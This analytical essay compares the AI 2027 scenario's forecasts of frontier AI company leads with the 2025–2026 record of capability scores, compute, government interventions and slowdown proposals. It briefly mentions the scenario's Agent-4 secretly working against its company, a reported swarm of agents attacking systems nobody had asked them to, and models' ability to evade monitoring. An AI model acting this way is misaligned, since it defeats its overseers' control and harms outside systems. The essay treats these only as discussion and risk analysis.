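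Competitors can still distil Agent-3-mini once OpenBrain releases it, but they would be copying a model already well below OpenBrain's best. Distillation also takes time. With a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain makes ten months of ordinary progress in each month a rival spends distilling.

Fogelson and colleagues point out that private methods could slow smaller developers considerably, but wouldn't stop them from eventually catching up on measures with a maximum, as long as some progress is still shared. That is a good reason to doubt that secrecy can protect a lead for decades, but OpenBrain, the leading company in AI 2027, needs secrecy to protect its lead for less than a year.

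## How far ahead the leading companies have been since 2025

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's only serious rival is Chinese. Within a week of the scenario's publication, a reviewer objected that the real frontier includes several American companies. The review, MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), gives its author's views rather than the institute's. It describes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "largely within spitting distance of each other". The reviewer thinks it very wrong to assume that every competitor is at least three months behind a single front-runner.

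According to the reviewer, the scenario team replies that the gaps will widen as the advantage of access to the best models starts to compound. The reviewer doubts this, and expects that staff and ideas will keep moving between companies and that each company will keep releasing its best models to attract investors and recruits. The reviewer predicts that in January 2027 competitors will be training agents less than two months behind the leader's, and that there will be no clear front-runner in August 2027.

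Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a broader objection in July 2025. He argued that AI 2027 lets the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's stay roughly the same, even though other people would also have capable AI to defend themselves.

These disagreements are mostly about 2027, so the record up to December 2026 can only partly settle them. It can show how large the gaps were at first and whether they had started to widen.

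### Measuring a lead in months

To measure a lead, you need a scale on which every model has a score. Epoch AI calculates its Capabilities Index from more than 50 benchmarks, using a formula that Ho and colleagues developed:

- score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0 and 100 per cent. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting the formula to all the known scores puts models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The highest capability score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to nearly a month of progress.

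*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes two ways to convert scores into a lag in months. A backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier reached the rival's present score. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, scored between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. A forward-looking lag is how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present score, so it's partly a forecast. scaling01 expected Chinese developers to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its launch in April 2026, or after about 8.6 months if Moonshot kept to its own trend.

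The measured gap depends a lot on which tests are used. Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to agents and short coding problems. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Developers can also tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, in which case they are further behind than their scores suggest.

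METR's time horizons can put a different company ahead than Epoch AI's index does. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and about 6 hours for Codex. If time horizons double every four months, as scaling01 assumes, Anthropic was four months ahead. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI was ahead by a little over a point, or about a month.

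The length of a lead also depends on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. Epoch AI records that OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it on 16 April 2025. Google first beat o3's score with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, seven months after o3's release and eleven months after its announcement.

### Who has led since April 2025

The table lists each model that took first place on Epoch AI's index. The scores from September 2026 onwards come from later versions of the index, so they aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

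| Model | Company | Release date | Score | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
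| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 2 September 2026 | 164 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 166 | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 174 | Roughly tied with GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November |

Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026. The lead passed from one company to another five times in that period. OpenAI held it for about three-quarters of the time, mostly because its new models overtook its own older ones. No model stayed ahead for long, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks. GPT-4, which led before them, had held first place for 352 days.

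Many of these leads are smaller than the index's margin of error, which is often about three points in either direction. Epoch AI scores Fable 5 at 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro in one version of the index, but 0.3 points below it in another. In that version, Anthropic took the lead only with Fable 5.1 and lost it a day later.

The September releases show that it can be hard to name a leader. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 on all of OpenAI's own tests, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the two models equally, though Astra cost about 40 per cent as much per task. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If AI research depends more on software engineering than on mathematics, Anthropic may have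 had the more useful model for it, even though OpenAI led the overall index.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a new set of 206 tasks in eleven fields including chip design, biology and AI research, but it did badly in software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

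Anthropic gradually caught up with OpenAI. It took seven months to beat o3's score, three and a half to match GPT-5, about two to match GPT-5.2 Pro, three to beat GPT-5.4 Pro and less than seven weeks to beat GPT-5.5 Pro.

The best score then rose faster, gaining 11.5 points between June and November 2026, compared with about six implied by the old trend. Revisions to the index may account for about three of those 11.5 points, since Epoch AI later raised GPT-6 Astra from 166 to 169. If access to the best models were already giving one company a compounding advantage, the top two should have started to separate during those months. In July, scaling01 calculated that Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 points a year and OpenAI's by 14. On those trends, Anthropic would have gained about 3.5 points on OpenAI by mid-November, but OpenAI drew level.

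This is only mild evidence against the scenario team's reply, because 3.5 points is close to the margin of error and the team expects the gaps to widen later. In AI 2027, competitors also seem to be catching up in late 2026.

### The companies behind the top two

The next table compares each developer's best public model with the leading one on two dates. "Months behind" counts from the release of the first model that beat the developer's score.

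| Developer | Score, 16 April 2025 | Points behind | Months behind | Score, 2 August 2026 | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 147.1 | 0 | 0 | 161.7 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 141.8 | 5.3 | 4 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 144.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 154.6 | 7.9 | 8 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 14.0 | 7 | 154.3 | 8.2 | 8 |
| xAI | 139.1 | 8.0 | 4 | 153.9 | 8.6 | 8 |
| Best Chinese developer | 139.7 | 7.3 | 4 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 5 |

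By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were well ahead of the other American companies. But the gap between first and last place had shrunk from 14 points to less than 9. Meta gained a lot of ground, xAI stayed about as many points behind, and Google fell back.

Google's position partly reflects the timing of its releases. Its best model in August was Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, and it had launched only smaller models since. Kan and colleagues call its November model, Gemini 4 Neon, an impressive improvement but "still overrated".

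AI 2027 put the other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain in late 2025. Google had been in first place three weeks before the end of that year, when Anthropic was up to five months behind OpenAI, xAI more than eight and Meta more than fifteen. The scenario's range was therefore right for Anthropic and xAI but not for Google or Meta. In August 2026 it was right for Google, Meta and xAI, but not for whichever of OpenAI and Anthropic was second. AI 2027 described most of the field fairly well but left out the close competitor that the reviewer expected.

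### China and open-weight models

AI 2027 puts DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July 2026. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored slightly below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

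Six months was therefore a good forecast of the gap between public models. It was probably too short for the internal models that the scenario compares, because American companies use their best models for some time before releasing them. scaling01 also thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing could add a month to the true gap.

The gap looks much smaller on some measures. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent and described it as near parity. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model was then 7.7 points behind the best American one, which is more than six months of progress at the average rate. Both figures can be right, because models many months apart can get similar scores on tests that are fairly easy for both.

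Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so their lag also indicates how soon anyone can have a model as good as today's leader. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January, compared with three months in its October 2025 analysis. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the usual rate of improvement, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the difference in score suggests a longer lag than four months. The two measures can differ because developers improve their public models in jumps.

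If OpenBrain kept its best AI private but public models stayed four to seven months behind it, its competitors would still have capable AI researchers. But if progress were three times as fast as usual, a four-month lag would mean a gap of 14 points instead of 5.

### Models the companies have not released

All these scores measure released models, but companies also hold stronger ones they have not released. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. One company could therefore be well ahead privately even if the public scores were level.

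On Anthropic's own version of the capability index, its best internal model in November scored about 7 points above Fable 5.2 and 10 above GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's public models had gained 9.5 points between June and November. At that rate, the internal model was three to four months ahead of Fable 5.2 and about five months ahead of Astra.

This would be a five-month lead over OpenAI only if OpenAI had nothing better than Astra, and Axios's report suggests it had something better. The hidden models make both companies' lead over everyone else larger than it looks, but we can't tell from them which of the two is ahead.

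The history of Mythos Preview gives a rough limit on how large a hidden lead between the leading companies has been. Anthropic's staff could use a version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch on 7 April. scaling01 estimates its score at 161, with a 90 per cent range from 158 to 166. The best public model in February, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156.2, so Anthropic seemed to have a private lead worth about four months of progress. But on 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. If the central estimate is right and the February version was already as good as the launched one, OpenAI was at most two months behind, and probably less, because it must have had GPT-5.5 Pro internally before releasing it.

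Comparing only generally available models can exaggerate a company's lead. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic's best generally available model, Opus 4.7, scored 155.9, so OpenAI appeared to lead by nearly six points. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview included, the two companies were about level.

Anthropic released Fable 5 three and a half months after it began using Mythos Preview, which had a similar score, internally. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2 in January 2027 and releases a smaller version of Agent-2's successor in July. Real companies have so far kept their best models private for less time, as the reviewer expected. As long as they keep releasing models, a large hidden lead should eventually appear as a jump that competitors can't match. Fable 5.2 was a five-point jump in November, and OpenAI matched it in about a week.

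### Has more compute meant a longer lead?

If compute determined capability, the developers with the most chips would have the best models. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's compute at the end of 2025. Those chips would mostly have affected 2026 models, so the last column is the better test.

| Developer | Compute rank, end of 2025 | Capability rank, end of 2025 | Capability rank, August 2026 |
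|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The companies rank similarly on compute and model performance, but five companies are too few to prove much, and the gaps in compute don't match the gaps in performance. Meta had only about 16 per cent less compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet its best model scored 17 points lower, equivalent to more than a year of progress. Google had nearly as much compute as OpenAI and fell eight months behind. Anthropic took first place with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute. The chips it rented from SpaceX can't explain that success, because the deal came in May 2026 and Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February.

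Patel's estimates imply that Moonshot has at most a tenth of the electrical capacity that OpenAI had at the start of 2026. Yet its model Kimi K3 scored higher than the best public models from Google, Meta and xAI. Tuning for benchmarks and distillation from American models may explain part of that score, and Moonshot could run far fewer copies of its model than those companies could of theirs.

Larger training runs haven't guaranteed a lead. Epoch AI gives speculative estimates of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which came out a month later. By those estimates, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute, yet it scored about three points lower.

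Compute still seems to matter for reaching first place. Every leader since April 2025 has been one of the three developers with the most chips at the end of that year. Between April 2025 and early August 2026, the closest any other developer came to the frontier was just under three months behind, when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. But among the top three, compute has been a poor guide to who leads and for how long. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute in 2027. That is a larger advantage than OpenAI had over Anthropic when Anthropic overtook it, but a much smaller one than OpenAI had over Moonshot.

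## How governments and deliberate slowdowns change the gap

In AI 2027, governments can change the gap between OpenBrain and DeepCent faster than either company can. The American government restricts China's chip supply, and the Chinese government pools the country's chips. In the slowdown ending, the American president also gives OpenBrain most of its domestic rivals' chips.

### Pooling chips in China and America

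In AI 2027, as in reality, American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese buyers. China still has about 12 per cent of the world's compute in mid-2026, because it smuggles Taiwanese chips, buys older ones and makes its own, which are about three years behind the best. China's leader then decides to nationalise AI research. Over the following year, the best Chinese researchers join a collective led by DeepCent and share their methods, data and chips. The collective's main data centre is in a secure zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and more than 80 per cent of China's new chips go to that zone.

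Chip stocks grow so fast that a government can concentrate most of them by directing only the new chips. If China's stock grew 2.25-fold a year, the rate Dean forecasts for the world, chips acquired after mid-2026 would make up about 60 per cent of China's total by August 2027. Sending four-fifths of those new chips to the zone would put about half of China's chips there, close to the scenario's figure for that month.

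The merger greatly increases the number of chips that DeepCent can use, although it adds no new ones. In mid-2026 the collective has almost half of China's compute, and by August 2027 it has nearly all of it. China's share of the world total has fallen to 10 per cent by then, so without the merger DeepCent would have about a quarter of OpenBrain's compute instead of half. The zone also protects the project from sabotage. The cyberattacks that the United States launches in retaliation for the theft of Agent-2 do no serious immediate damage.

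China's leading developers were still releasing competing models in the summer of 2026. This doesn't yet count against the forecast, because their merger in the AI 2027 scenario isn't complete until 2027.

Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers had less compute than American ones because of export controls, Chinese chips that were slower and harder to obtain, and much less access to capital. The shortage had pushed them to look for more efficient methods. Such methods are more useful now that some frontier models need so little training compute.

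In AI 2027's scenario, the White House tightens export controls again in August 2027 and makes plans in case America's lead shrinks. The government would then use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to take data centres from trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain.

| Share of the world's AI compute | August 2027 | After the transfer |
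|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 50% |
| Other American users | 50% | 20% |
| China | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 20% | 20% |

The government can't easily combine the last 20 per cent of compute held by American users, because it is scattered among small sites, used for critical work or too hard to secure.

In the slowdown ending, the president carries out the plan in November 2027, shutting down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and selling most of their compute to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that this is possible because the rivals' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, in return for a role in the merged project. OpenBrain's advantage over DeepCent rises from 2:1 to 5:1. In the race ending, OpenBrain relies on Agent-4's research to stay ahead.

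A transfer like this could have an even larger effect in the real industry, where the leading companies are more evenly matched. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, giving OpenAI the compute of the next four American developers would have multiplied OpenAI's compute by 3.5, compared with 2.5 for OpenBrain. OpenAI would then have had nearly six times as much compute as all Chinese companies together owned.

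The American government has already threatened an AI company with the Defense Production Act, though to gain military access to its model rather than to move its chips to a competitor. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to accept unrestricted military use of Claude, according to the newsletter ExoBrain (2026). If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might compel it under the act.

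### How long a lead can pay for a slowdown

A company several months ahead can use some of its lead to make its AI safer and still finish first, but without a lead it may believe that any delay will let a rival win. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent when its safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. The team wants to go back to an older model, while others argue that this would give up America's lead. In the slowdown ending, the committee overseeing OpenBrain votes 6–4 to slow down.

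The decision greatly slows OpenBrain's research. Agent-4 could make AI research 70 times faster, but its replacement, Safer-1, makes it only 20 times faster at first. A month of research with Safer-1 therefore achieves about as much as nine days with Agent-4. Even in the hopeful ending, the slowdown uses up OpenBrain's two-month lead by December, and the company needs its former rivals' chips to rebuild it.

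The leading companies of 2026 had even shorter leads. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario, puts two strong American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain. In November 2026, OpenAI caught up with Anthropic's newest public model in about a week.

The main practical argument for coordination is that an American company that slowed down alone could lose its lead within weeks, but if all the American frontier developers slowed down together, they would have much longer before a Chinese competitor caught up. In the summer of 2026, the best Chinese public model was about five months behind the American frontier.

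### Two interrupted releases

In May 2026 the American government was considering a formal review of new AI models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, although the president wrote in his order on government access to new models that it did not require licensing.

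The withdrawal doesn't seem to have helped Anthropic's competitors catch up much technically. Fable 5 had taken first place on Epoch AI's index three days before the order, and the next model to take first place was Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in September. Competitors may have gained customers, as OpenAI's revenue was sharply higher in July than in the second quarter. But its revenue kept growing after Anthropic's models returned, so the withdrawal may have had little to do with the increase.

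Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had voluntarily shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If the model was better than GPT-6 Astra, which held first place until 9 November, releasing it might have widened OpenAI's lead in October and perhaps kept the company from then falling behind Anthropic for a week.

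These are weak tests of the scenario's dilemma, because both companies could presumably continue their research. OpenBrain has to decide whether to stop using its best AI researcher, which would be a much greater sacrifice than delaying a product.

### Proposals for a common limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and he cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

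Amodei proposes that each company give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still opposes a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible and could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Anthropic postponed its next large pre-training run as one of several voluntary steps.

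Pachocki has a narrower proposal, in which OpenAI and other developers would set common limits based partly on how low a model's pre-training loss may fall. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specified milestone. Altman hopes the whole field will agree to such limits. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thought loss was a much better basis for the limits than compute because more efficient methods account for much of the recent acceleration.

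Kaplan welcomed the idea but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit, because it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he also objected that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Companies might also respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against people's intentions. He would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

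Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could cheat on such a limit. For example, a capable model that never uses the letter Z would have infinite measured loss, because it would give no probability to any text containing a Z. Outside auditors would probably catch this, but subtler changes to the training data or method would be harder to judge. Larsen and colleagues also think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for further post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the limit because a flawed standard could be improved later.

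Several of AI 2027's authors want a much longer delay. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July.

### Whether trailing developers would catch up

Any slowdown that leaves out a competitor gives that competitor time to catch up. Suppose American companies halve their pace while a Chinese developer five months behind keeps its own. The gap would close in about ten months, less than the year or two that Amodei wants. Catching up would probably take longer in practice, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. Amodei wants to keep export controls during the slowdown to preserve America's lead while seeking China's cooperation.

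The type of limit also affects the gap. A fixed ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets everyone else catch up, while the same speed limit for all companies keeps them in roughly the same order. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. The type of limit matters to this objection because Anthropic would risk its lead under a ceiling but could protect it with a speed limit.

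A limit on the models that companies train may not stop them from finding better training methods, which would then accumulate unused. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, six months of unused methods would make the same chips about 2.4 times as effective for training. A company that broke the limit could use these methods to jump ahead, and a rival that stole them could catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research into pre-training methods too. Even without a limit on research, they think the time gained could be worth the risk of faster progress later.

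Racing ahead may not protect the lead either. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained a superhuman AI researcher, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Slowing down would give American companies more time to improve their security before they had such a model.

### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements to limit production. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

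Most antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Legislation would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with competitors. Companies could also adopt the same limit separately, but each would have to trust its competitors to keep to it.

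### Small training runs and hidden data centres

An international agreement has to cover developers that don't want to cooperate, and governments can find large data centres more easily than they can inspect training methods. Plan A relies on this when it proposes making new training methods public, because governments would be monitoring every group of chips large enough to use them. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure undermines this reasoning, since a frontier model can need less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

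Ten thousand H100s provide one two-thousandth of the computing power that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. At 30 per cent utilisation, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about thirteen months. If published methods became six times as efficient over the next year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about two months. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so the pause couldn't last as long.

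Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Based on his guesses about Fable 5 and the newest methods, matching Fable 5's ability would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and a better model would take more. Even monitors concerned only with models at least as good as Fable 5 would have to watch for fairly small data centres.

Evaluators inside a company could check how it uses its chips instead of just counting them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI does and how well they oversee their AI agents. This could help enforce limits among companies that cooperate, but it could not uncover a secret project.

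A secret project would still have too few chips to run many experiments. In discussing a treaty between America and China, AI 2027 estimates that a project with 5 per cent of the previous compute could do research only about 5 per cent as fast. But Plan A would weaken this limit on secret projects by making new methods public, which a secret project could use without doing the research itself.
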